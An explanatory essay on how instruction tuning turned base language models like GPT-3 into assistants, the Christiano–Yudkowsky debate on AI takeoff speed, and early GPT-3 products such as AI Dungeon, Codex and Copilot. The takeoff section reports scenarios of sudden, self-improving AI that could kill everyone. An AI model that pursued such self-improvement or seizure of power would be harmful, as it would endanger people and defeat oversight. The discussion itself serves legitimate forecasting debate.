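# Instruction tuning, ChatGPT and the usefulness of language models

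## What a base language model does and what instruction tuning changes

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model carry out requests instead of merely continuing them. In 2020 the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise and answer questions, although few people could get it to do so reliably. In January 2022 OpenAI announced that its customers' default model was now InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on instructions and human preferences. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, a closely related model tuned for conversation and open to anyone with a web browser.

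Instruction tuning cost very little compared with training the base model, yet the public response to ChatGPT was enormous. People who argue about how AI progress happens have therefore treated the episode as evidence. Its meaning depends on what the model did before instruction tuning and what the tuning changed.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given any stretch of text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write anything, the program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer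 text. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the long first stage of training. The developer collects web pages, books and computer code and runs the model over them. At each position, the developer adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Andrej Karpathy (2023) said in a talk at Microsoft's Build conference that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, and that LLaMA, a later model from Meta, was trained on 1.4 trillion, using about 2,000 processors for 21 days. Training at this scale stores a good deal of knowledge in the weights, because a program cannot reliably finish a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own* without some trace of the fact. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text.

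A base model continues the user's text, called the prompt, as if it were the opening of a document, and sometimes the continuation is an answer. After "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", the most likely next token is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". A question without the "Q:" and "A:" labels is a much weaker sign that an answer comes next. According to course slides from Waterloo NLP, the training data contained many lists of questions, such as homework assignments, so the model writes another question.

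*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, gives examples of GPT-3's responses to prompts. Asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 added three more story assignments in French. When the prompt was a question about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it added four options labelled A to D, as in an exam. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and they mention that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. A user therefore could not know beforehand whether GPT-3 would answer a prompt or continue it as some other kind of document.

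### One request put four ways

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, opens with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. This is quite a good continuation, since the subjects and phrasing fit and the result could pass for a page of teaching exercises, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to explain the moon landing to a curious child.

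Now suppose the user types "Q:" before the same request and "A:" after it. In most documents laid out this way, an answer follows the "A:", so an explanation of the moon landing becomes a likely continuation. In a LessWrong post, *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, rpglover64 (2023) asked what tuning does to GPT-3, and a user called Jozdien replied with a demonstration of this format. Base GPT-3 answered, then began to repeat itself and produce new questions. New questions are also normal for a document, since a page with one question and answer usually has more. Somebody has to cut off the extra text. The format also does nothing to make the explanation short or childlike.

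A few-shot prompt deals with that by giving worked examples of the task before the real question. The user might write out two earlier questions, about rain and about shadows, each with a two-sentence answer that a small child could follow, and put the moon landing third. The model then takes the length and tone of its answer from the examples. Slides from Berkeley's CS 288 course (2026) show the effect with translation. When the prompt only asks for a Chinese translation of a sentence about a homework-eating hippopotamus, the model writes another request, about a giraffe. It translates the hippopotamus sentence when the prompt first gives two English sentences with their Chinese versions.

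Jurafsky and Martin point out that even examples with wrong answers can improve results, which suggests that the examples mostly specify the task and the format. They also stress that prompting does not change any of the model's weights. The ability must therefore already have been in the model, apart from any information the examples supply.

Finally, the instruction-tuned model gets the request with no labels or examples. InstructGPT produced one sentence about people going to the moon, taking pictures and sending them back for everyone to see. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time, which suggests that a good prompt makes up some of the difference but far from all of it.

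### What the later training does

Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors write example requests with good answers, typically tens of thousands of them by Karpathy's estimate, and the developer trains the model on these examples. The model still learns to predict the next token, but every document now consists of a request and a competent response. After enough examples, a response becomes the most likely continuation of a request, whether or not the prompt ends with "A:".

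Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. The model generates several answers to one request, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The first model then generates many more answers, and the developer adjusts its weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Karpathy said that the field had no agreed explanation of why this improves on SFT. He suggested that it helps because judging an answer is easier than writing one, so a contractor who could not write a decent haiku about paperclips can still pick the best of several.

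The step also makes the outputs less varied. Karpathy still preferred a base model for jobs such as extending a list of invented Pokémon names. Instruction tuning in the broad sense includes both steps, but some writers use the term only for SFT, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) did in an earlier draft of their textbook.

Assistants such as ChatGPT add a chat format, which divides text into turns. One special marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. The software usually puts a system prompt first, a passage of standing instructions that the user does not see. When somebody types a question, the software wraps it in these markers, and the model continues the document from the start of the assistant's turn. This is the same "Q: ... A:" trick, except that the developer has built it into both the training and the product, so the user does not need to know about it.

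The format also helped the people who produced the training data. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that completing a text "in a nice or helpful way" had been a poorly defined task for data labellers, but that they had an intuitive sense of what a helpful robot should be like.

People disagree about how much of this is new ability. OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone, because the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little. In the LessWrong thread, Jozdien largely agreed, and held that no longer needing the wrapper was not a qualitative difference. rpglover64 had called instruction following a new capability that draws on the knowledge gained from prediction, and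 was not persuaded.

The compute argument is weaker than it looks. So little training could hardly teach a model a language or a large body of knowledge, but it could well teach a habit, and dependable instruction following may be a habit that no prompt produces. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recommends a more informative comparison, in which the base and tuned versions of one model take the same tests, each in its intended format. This helps show which knowledge the base model already had and which behaviour tuning only made more reliable.

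### Four quantities that can move separately

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word, usually "capability", for four different things. Latent capability is what a model can do under the best low-effort method of drawing it out, whether or not ordinary users ever see it. Elicitation is any low-effort step that draws out this capability, such as a prompt, light training or a software wrapper. Elicited performance is what the model does under the method people actually use. Usefulness is the value people get from the model in real tasks. Adoption is how many people use it, and how much.

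How useful a base model is can depend heavily on how it is prompted. In a hypothetical case, a town council buys one to draft replies to residents' letters. A specialist using carefully built few-shot prompts gets a usable draft for 70 letters in 100, while clerks who just type what they want get one for 10.

| Stage | Usable drafts per 100, best cheap method | Usable drafts per 100, plain request | Minutes saved per letter | Clerks using it |
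|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model arrives | 70 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Supplier tunes it on instructions | 70 | 65 | 1 | 5 |
| Council simplifies its checking rules | 70 | 65 | 9 | 5 |
| Council installs it on every desk | 70 | 65 | 9 | 400 |

Tuning multiplies the clerks' success rate by more than six but saves them almost no time, because the council's rules still require them to check every draft against the files, which takes about as long as writing the letter. They save time only when the council changes those rules, without any change to the model. A reporter who counts users would date the breakthrough to the last row, while the specialist would deny that there had been one. If the supplier then trained a better base model that could produce 90 successful drafts under expert prompts, but didn't release it, latent capability would rise sharply without anyone at the council noticing.

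These gaps exist in practice, though real cases are less clean. Schulman told Patel that even if developers stopped improving their models, use would still grow a great deal as people worked out how to fit them into different processes. The models the public sees can also lag behind the best ones. The programmer Simon Willison has remarked that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model, though many people would expect it to be the cleverest version. He was prompted by a comment in which Karpathy contrasted voice mode's blunders over simple questions with the hour-long programming jobs that the best coding model OpenAI sells completes.

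Two of the definitions are ambiguous. Whether a capability counts as latent depends on which methods of eliciting it count as low-effort. If light training counts, then instruction tuning is itself elicitation, and the claim that it only brought out existing capabilities is true almost by definition. If only prompts count, the claim could be false. Usefulness could mean either the total saving or the saving on each letter. In the last row, the council's total saving rises eightyfold, although no clerk saves more time on any letter.

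The usual story of ChatGPT leaves out these distinctions. On a lecture slide in *Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Chan Young Park (2026) asks what happened between 2020 and 2022 and answers "Post-training!" That may be largely right, but more than the tuning had changed by late 2022. Schulman says that ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, a newer base model that finished training at the beginning of that year. RLHF Book's lecture *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* describes ChatGPT as having better format and style, but also as a better product that people could use every day.

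Adoption of language models clearly jumped in 2022, but it is much less certain whether their usefulness, elicited performance or latent capability also jumped, and whether the cause was instruction tuning, the new base model, the chat interface or free access. The answer matters to the takeoff debate, which is about whether advanced AI will arrive gradually or suddenly, because one side expects that adding a single missing piece can produce an abrupt gain.

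## The missing-piece argument before ChatGPT, 2018 to 2021

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Some people who expect a sudden takeoff argue that skills are complementary, meaning that each is of little use without the others. A system could then have almost everything it needs for a task and still be nearly useless until someone adds the missing piece, when all its other skills become useful at once.

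### A task with one weak step

Suppose a task has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system has a 0.9 chance of success at four of the steps and a 0.05 chance at the fifth, so its chance of finishing the task is 0.9⁴ × 0.05, or about 3%. If a developer raises the chance at the weak step to 0.9, the chance of finishing becomes 59%. The system is now 18 times as likely to finish, although its other four skills haven't changed.

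Someone who saw only finished tasks would have had little warning. The system used to fail 97 times in 100, and improving its strong skills would barely have changed that, since even with the other four steps perfect it would have succeeded only 5% of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known proponent of fast takeoff, suggested in 2008 that general intelligence might be like a machine that gains most of its power when the last gear is added.

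Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to develop RLHF, replied to arguments of this kind in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected designers to make early AI systems as useful as they could, and to add any very helpful ingredient early, even if they had to sacrifice speed or spend more money. In the five-step task, an extra percentage point on the weak step raises the overall success rate by 0.66 of a point, while an extra point on a strong step raises it by less than 0.04. A developer who can tell which step is weak therefore has good reason to start with it, and will probably get a mediocre version working before a good one.

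| Chance of success at the weak step | Chance of finishing the task | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | |
| 0.3 | 20% | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 39% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 59% | 1.5 times |

The total gain is still 18-fold, but it comes in stages, and somebody could sell the systems in the middle rows. The arithmetic doesn't show whether real progress looks like this. For it to do so, it has to be possible to do the weak step moderately well, and developers have to know that it is the weak one. The stages also have to be far enough apart for people to notice them, because three releases in three weeks would look like a jump to nearly everyone.

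An easy alternative is to have a person do the weak step. If that person never fails at the fifth step, the unimproved system finishes 66% of its tasks. Specialists who wrote few-shot prompts for GPT-3 did something similar by turning a request into a document that the model could continue.

### The argument on Discord

In September 2021 Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's essay passage by passage on a Discord server, and the two then argued for several hours. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published the transcript. Christiano asked for a precedent for prototypes that go straight from doing nothing to having a large impact. Yudkowsky offered an electrical device that starts working when someone attaches the plug, then said this was a bad analogy. He thought a better one was an AI system that only starts working after somebody tells its builders about batch normalisation, a technique that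 keeps the numbers inside a neural network in a steady range during training.

Christiano agreed that this would happen "all the time" to individual projects, but not at the state of the art. A team that has never heard of a standard technique can gain enormously from learning it, but the leading teams have already made the easy improvements. He allowed some exceptions. A field can advance suddenly when a large laboratory takes over from lone programmers, which was how he explained AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. A fast-improving newcomer can also suddenly overtake the leaders, although he expected most newcomers to release something while it was still slightly worse than the existing product. He thought that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would have invested trillions of dollars in the relevant research and few easy improvements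 would be left.

Yudkowsky doubted that the money would go to the right approach. The world was spending plenty on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and plenty on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but hardly anyone was working on the designs that succeeded. A trillion-dollar industry could likewise miss an approach slightly different from the ones it was funding.

This is a weakness in Christiano's reply, which works best when the weak step is obvious. A new user could at least notice within minutes that GPT-3 tended to continue a request instead of carrying it out. But noticing a fault is easier than knowing that it has a cheap remedy, and the reply holds only if developers look for the remedy early.

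Yudkowsky also argued that partial versions can exist without mattering much. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but in his view only its successor, AlphaFold 2, was good enough to start replacing other methods. The same could happen with the five-step task. If nobody will use a system that fails more than half the time, the versions that succeed 20% and 39% of the time go unused. The system then goes from useless to substantially useful when the 59% version arrives, even though the success rate rose in stages.

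The dispute also covered AI that improves itself. Christiano had written that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. Yudkowsky answered with the example of nuclear chain reactions, which shrink when the multiplication factor (the average number of further fissions that each fission causes) is 0.999 and grow when it is 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction is about one 22,000th of its starting size, while the second has grown about 22,000-fold. The tiny change in the factor matters so much because of a feedback loop, not a missing piece. Even an abrupt episode is therefore weak evidence about self-improving AI if it has no such loop.

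### Chimpanzees and steam engines

Yudkowsky repeatedly cited human evolution as a precedent. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but nowhere near 10% of the impact on their environment. A fairly small biological change seems to have made the difference between using sticks to catch termites and building nuclear plants.

Christiano answered that natural selection had never favoured these abilities. It favours reproduction, and a chimpanzee gains few offspring from being slightly better at science or at passing on technology. Large improvements in those abilities could therefore be easy to reach for a long time without evolving. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness directly, so he expected it to rise much more steadily. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), illustrated this with a company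 that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the chief executive had neglected something any profit-seeking firm would have done years before.

Yudkowsky granted that people were already trying to build general systems, and that this should change the shape of the curve somewhat. But he thought Christiano had only found a reason why AI might differ from evolution, and had then gone back to assuming smooth progress without showing what would produce it. Evolution had shaped the human brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, yet it turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. Yudkowsky took this to mean that some small changes in design extend a mind's abilities to many new areas at once, and that AI developers might come across one too.

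Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee case should not count for much, which seems right because it leaves the main question open. Abilities might have jumped because evolution was not selecting for them, as Christiano thought, or because they are of little use below some threshold, in which case selecting for them directly would not make progress much smoother. Culture may have such a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong, compared with about 20 at 95%. A small gain in accuracy therefore doubles how long a discovery survives and raises the chance that somebody will build on it.

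A reader who commented on the debate illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a steam locomotive. While an important part is missing, the locomotive goes only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h. Once the part is installed, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Christiano keeps asking when it will travel at 20 km/h, and the answer is only briefly, on the way to full speed.

Another reader objected that steam engines had not developed this way. Early ones were inefficient pumps, and engineers needed many improvements before an engine could move its own weight. Both descriptions are accurate. Taking a part out of a finished locomotive shows how much the design depends on that part, but not that engineers had built everything else first and were waiting for it. Earlier engines had cruder versions of most parts and did simpler work. The five-step calculation has the same limitation. It gives the value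 of the last improvement to an otherwise complete system, so it describes history only if developers really did leave one step far behind the rest.

A missing piece can produce an abrupt gain in practice only if someone has built the other parts to a high standard while the weak one stayed weak. This can happen when the other parts are useful for another purpose, or when developers improve them all together without aiming at the final task. Pretraining is close to the second case, because it rewards a model for predicting text and not for doing what a user asks.

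### What each man expected to see first

Christiano's forecast was mainly economic. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that accompanied his essay, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by current standards. Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world radically before the most powerful ones arrived. By Alexander's account, he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

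Christiano expected AI to become gradually more useful in one industry after another. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, which would greatly speed up programming long before the end of the process. If a system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he thought a system years earlier would have been able to do it in a month.

Yudkowsky mainly expected world growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone. He saw no reason for the world economy to double in four years before then, partly because he thought regulation was the real limit on growth. He said researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so faster design would change little. He could still imagine large AI businesses emerging over the following ten years, including self-driving cars, a much better version of OpenAI's code-writing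 model Codex, and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions.

Yudkowsky's view was consistent with so many outcomes before the end that he and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. The most promising subject was Codex, a descendant of GPT-3. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually, reaching less than $320 million a year after five doublings. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

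Christiano and Yudkowsky considered a bet on revenue from Codex, which Christiano would win if it grew smoothly and Yudkowsky would win if it grew in jumps. Christiano objected that programmers might be slow to adopt even a tool that had suddenly improved, which would hide the jump. Yudkowsky replied that competition could hold down a company's earnings even while its customers benefited greatly. Both objections arise because users and revenue, the easiest things to count, are not the same as usefulness.

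Christiano and Yudkowsky did give probabilities for one question in the comments below the transcript, which was whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave 8% and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but a twofold difference in odds on one question is modest evidence. The question was also more about how fast AI would improve at mathematics than about missing pieces.

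### What they said about GPT-3

Both men cited GPT-3 as evidence for their own side. Yudkowsky grouped it with AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 as a development that had caught believers in smooth progress unprepared, and said that many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He was not especially impressed by its intelligence and called its generality "weirdly shallow". He thought it was less deeply general than a chimpanzee, though better than one at many problems that people could frame as producing typical human text. He said it might look like a forerunner of something in hindsight but was below the threshold for transforming society.

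Christiano thought that GPT-3 fit his expectations much better than Yudkowsky's, because he thought such models improved continuously as developers made them larger. He applied the same reasoning to Codex, which Yudkowsky said had suddenly appeared at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that Codex was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but thought it was still not useful. He said that developers tend to build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a big deal, and then gradually improve it.

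Neither man's claim about GPT-3 is worth much as evidence, since both made their claims after the fact. Yudkowsky told Christiano that being unsurprised in retrospect was not enough, and credited Dario Amodei, who had worked on the GPT models at OpenAI, with having predicted the result. Christiano likewise complained that Yudkowsky kept saying history had proved him right without having predicted anything specific. After November 2022, the two sides could also interpret ChatGPT in their own ways.

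### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used Christiano's economic definition to ask whether a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. Its researchers used estimates of past world output to check whether each doubling of the economy had followed an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. But a chatbot could become far more useful without any visible effect on world output. For single technologies, the group measures a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress.

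In the five-step task, the chance of finishing jumped from 3% to 59%. That jump equals 28 years of progress if the chance had been rising by two percentage points a year, but just over four years if it had been doubling every year. If a person had been handling the weak step all along, the system was already finishing 66% of its tasks, so by that measure there was no jump.

Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, except that arbitrary decisions about release dates would determine the size of each step. A company that keeps its 20% and 39% versions to itself and releases only the final version gives the public an 18-fold improvement in a day, although its own researchers saw no abrupt change.

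## Products built on GPT-3 before chat assistants, 2020 to 2022

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, companies were already selling products that ran on GPT-3 or its descendants, including games, search tools, programming assistants and tools for writing advertising copy. How big a step ChatGPT was depends on what people could already do with these models. A base model continues whatever text it is given, and the developers of each product had to hide this behavior, make it harmless or build the product around it.

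### Prompts that the customer never saw

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers on 11 June 2020 through an API (application programming interface), which let other companies' programs send text to the model and receive its continuation. OpenAI (2020) told developers they could "program" the model by showing it a few examples of what they wanted. The launch was a private beta, so developers had to apply for access. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* lists Quizlet, Reddit and the chatbot company Replika among the firms that had tried the API before the launch. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications by September, when it announced that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

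The fullest early figures come from OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), published nine months after the launch. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. The word count doesn't measure usefulness, because it includes any text that customers later deleted.

Copywriting tools such as Jasper and Copy.ai show how a developer could hide the base model's quirks from users. For example, a shop owner who wants a description of a raincoat fills in a form with its name and features. The software adds the features to the end of a document that already contains several examples, each a list of features followed by a good description. It then adds the word "Description:" and sends the whole document to GPT-3. The most likely continuation is a description in the same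 style, and the tool shows her only that description.

This is a few-shot prompt, but a specialist writes it once for all customers. The software also has to stop the model from generating another made-up product after the first. The API let developers set a stop sequence, which is text that ends the output when the model produces it. The sample program in Changelog's *OpenAI now has an API* stops at the first line break and allows at most 100 tokens. Copywriting suited this method because a customer could ask for several versions and throw most of them away.

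OpenAI built similar tricks into the API. One feature searched a developer's documents for passages relevant to a question and added those passages to the prompt. Another classified each item using a few-shot prompt built from the labelled examples closest to it. Algolia, which sells search software, combined GPT-3 with its own search technology and tested the system on 2.1 million news articles. Algolia reported that the system accurately answered complex questions four times as often as BERT, an older language model from Google.

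These claims come from OpenAI's marketing, which also includes a testimonial that points to a limitation. Abran Maldonado, who worked with many first-time developers, said the most successful were "great communicators" who could master the nuances of prompt design. So even product developers' results depended on a skill that had little to do with the product itself.

OpenAI's rules also limited which products could be released. The company reviewed each application before it could go live, and it thought open-ended applications, which let users generate large amounts of text from any prompt, were especially easy to misuse. A general assistant is about as open-ended as an application can be, so a developer who had built a good one might not have received permission to release it. The shortage of such assistants in 2020 and 2021 is therefore weaker evidence about GPT-3's abilities than it seems.

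### A game with no wrong answers

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which players type any action they like and a language model writes what happens next. Its creator, Nick Walton, released a version based on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, in December 2019. According to Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing’s Horizons* (2020), 100,000 people played it in the first week, although running it took some technical skill. Walton's company, Latitude, then got early access to GPT-3 and charged $10 a month for a version of the game built on it. By August 2020 Walton was reporting more than a million monthly users.

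The base model suited the game because it continued whatever text it was given, as a narrator does. A story also has no correct answer. If the model adds a dragon that nobody asked for, the player has a new problem to deal with, whereas an invented fact in a letter to a customer is an error. Better models still improved the game. The AI researcher Janelle Shane, who had played as a goose in the GPT-2 version, repeated the experiment in July 2020 and found the game much better at keeping track of her wings and beak.

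Latitude used more than prompts to adapt GPT-3 for AI Dungeon. The game's announcement of its GPT-3 version, Dragon, describes several weeks of work with OpenAI that included fine-tuning the model on data from the game. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), added that the software removed incomplete sentences, blocked certain tokens and gave the model only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. The lightly fine-tuned model took turns with the player and responded to whatever they typed. This format was already close to that of a chat assistant, although Latitude had trained the model to tell stories rather than to help.

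Walton posted his explanation because he had noticed people using AI Dungeon to test GPT-3's general abilities. He warned them that it was a poor test, partly because GPT-2 wrote the first passage after any custom prompt. This was meant to stop people from getting access to GPT-3 without applying to OpenAI. TechBuzz News' *AI Dungeon Maker Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming* called the game one of the only ways for a novice to experience GPT-3. Walton recalled in a March 2023 CNBC report, republished by Newsio, that marketers had even used the fantasy game to write promotional copy.

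The game was popular but expensive to run. Latitude reported 1.5 million monthly users by early 2021, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Latitude raises $3.3 million for its AI platform*. Walton estimated that the company's spending on OpenAI's models and Amazon's servers peaked that year at nearly $200,000 a month. That is only about 13 cents per user if both figures are from the same period, but covering it would have taken 20,000 subscribers at $10 a month. By the end of 2021 Latitude had moved to a cheaper model from another company, AI21 Labs. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that OpenAI had promoted the game as an example of its technology's commercial potential.

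### How OpenAI made Codex

Programming was a more obviously practical use. GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although OpenAI had not trained it specifically to do so. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by training models of the GPT-3 family further on code. OpenAI collected 159 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It trained the models on this material for 100 billion tokens, still with the objective of predicting the next token.

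To test the result, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. They wrote the problems by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts as correct only if it passes a set of automatic tests.

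| Model | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT, 12 billion parameters, no extra training on code | 0% |
| Largest free model of Tabnine, an existing code-completion product | 2.6% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters, a general model with some code in its data | 11.6% |
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% |
| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion parameters, trained further on standalone functions | 37.7% |

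The jump from 0% to 28.8% probably came mostly from new learning rather than from unlocking what GPT already knew. The extra training used a third as many tokens as the whole pretraining of GPT-3, so it could teach a great deal. To the researchers' surprise, a model that started as GPT also ended up no better than one trained on code from scratch, although it learned faster. Most of the skill that HumanEval measures must therefore have come from the code.

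The further gain from Codex to Codex-S looks more like elicitation. Files on GitHub contain many things besides functions that match a description, so the researchers trained Codex further on up to 50,000 problems in the same form as the test, using less than a tenth as many tokens as before. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose by nine percentage points. Codex could already solve over 70% of the problems if it had 100 attempts at each and the tests were used to select a correct one, so the additional training made many correct answers it could already produce more likely to come first.

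Codex still behaved like a base model in some ways. It kept writing more functions after the requested one, so the researchers used stop sequences to cut it off. It readily wrote code to fit a description, because code usually follows a docstring in a file, but it was hard to get it to describe existing code, so OpenAI trained a separate model for that. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also included an instruction to write correct code. Code tends to be followed by code of similar quality, and the effect of the bugs was greater in larger models.

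It was also poor at long instructions. When the researchers asked for a chain of simple operations on text, such as changing it to lower case and then removing every third character, each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so four more would reduce it to between a 16th and an 81st of its starting level. A product that suggests a line or a function at a time largely avoids this problem, because the programmer has already split the work into small pieces.

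### Copilot and the first controlled trial

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, built GitHub Copilot with OpenAI. It launched Copilot as a beta in June 2021, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022). Copilot runs inside a developer's code editor. It sends some of the surrounding code to a version of Codex and shows the continuation as a suggestion, which the developer can accept or ignore. Developers don't need to craft a prompt, because the unfinished file serves as one and they want the model to continue it.

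OpenAI also offered Codex directly to developers, announcing a free private beta in August 2021. It said that Codex could now turn simple commands in English into actions in other software (OpenAI, 2021). This was closer to instruction following, but Copilot drew the larger audience. GitHub (2022) put Copilot on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month and said that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview. In files where they had it switched on, Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python.

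ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* reports that developers accepted only 26% of Copilot's suggestions. A tool can still be useful at that rate if rejecting a bad suggestion takes a second or two, as it often does for a single line of code. The clerks in the hypothetical town council had a more accurate model, but checking its output took them much longer.

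Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested whether Copilot saved programmers time. They believed theirs was the first controlled experiment on AI tools in professional software development. Between 15 May and 20 June 2022, they recruited 95 programmers, most of them from India and Pakistan, through the freelancing site Upwork. They randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot, while the other 50 worked without it but could search the web.

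Every participant had to write a simple HTTP server in JavaScript. A real HTTP server sends web pages to browsers, but this one only had to read a request as a piece of text and return the right response. Participants could see the 12 automatic tests that their code had to pass. Timing started when they opened the task and stopped when their code first passed all 12 tests. Faster participants earned more, with $80 for finishing in 71 minutes and $20 for finishing in 161.

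The programmers with Copilot who finished the task took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for those without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The trial is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but its estimate of how much is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a reduction of 21% to one of 89%, which means working about 1.3 to nine times as fast.

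Copilot had no clear effect on whether people finished the task. GitHub's *Research* (2022) gives completion rates of 78% with the tool and 70% without, which works out to 35 finishers in each group, and the difference was well within what chance could produce. The times cover only people who finished, and the finishers in the two groups may differ slightly. Four people without Copilot took more than 300 minutes, but the result held when the researchers excluded them. Five people assigned to Copilot never finished signing up for it, which probably made the measured effect a little smaller.

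A short, standard exercise with ready-made tests is close to ideal for a completion tool, since GitHub is full of similar code. Work on a large existing program also involves finding out what to change and agreeing on it with coworkers. Peng and colleagues didn't measure that or the quality of the code, and three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming tools, reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain than GitHub's, and that the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found a gain roughly half as large. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a randomised trial inside a company, found that developers with AI were about 21% faster. Even so, a descendant of GPT-3 was measurably saving professionals time five months before ChatGPT appeared.

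The participants' own impressions were less informative, because those who had used Copilot and those who had only watched a one-minute video about it gave the same average estimate, a 35% increase in productivity.

### A growing market or a few niches

OpenAI's revenue gives some idea of what these products were worth to paying customers. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) cites company documents that projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022. ChatGPT was free and was available for only the last month of that year, so nearly all the revenue must have come from other products. OpenAI expected to spend over $416 million on computing and data in the same year.

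| Date | Product | Users or output | Revenue or price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | AI Dungeon, on GPT-2 | 100,000 players in the first week | – | Publishers Weekly |
| June 2020 | GPT-3 API, private beta | – | Free for two months | VentureBeat |
| August 2020 | AI Dungeon | Over 1 million monthly users | $10 a month for the GPT-3 version | Publishers Weekly |
| Early 2021 | AI Dungeon | 1.5 million monthly users | – | GamesIndustry.biz |
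| March 2021 | GPT-3 API | Over 300 applications, 4.5 billion words a day | – | OpenAI |
| 2021 to 2022 | Jasper and Copy.ai | – | – | – |
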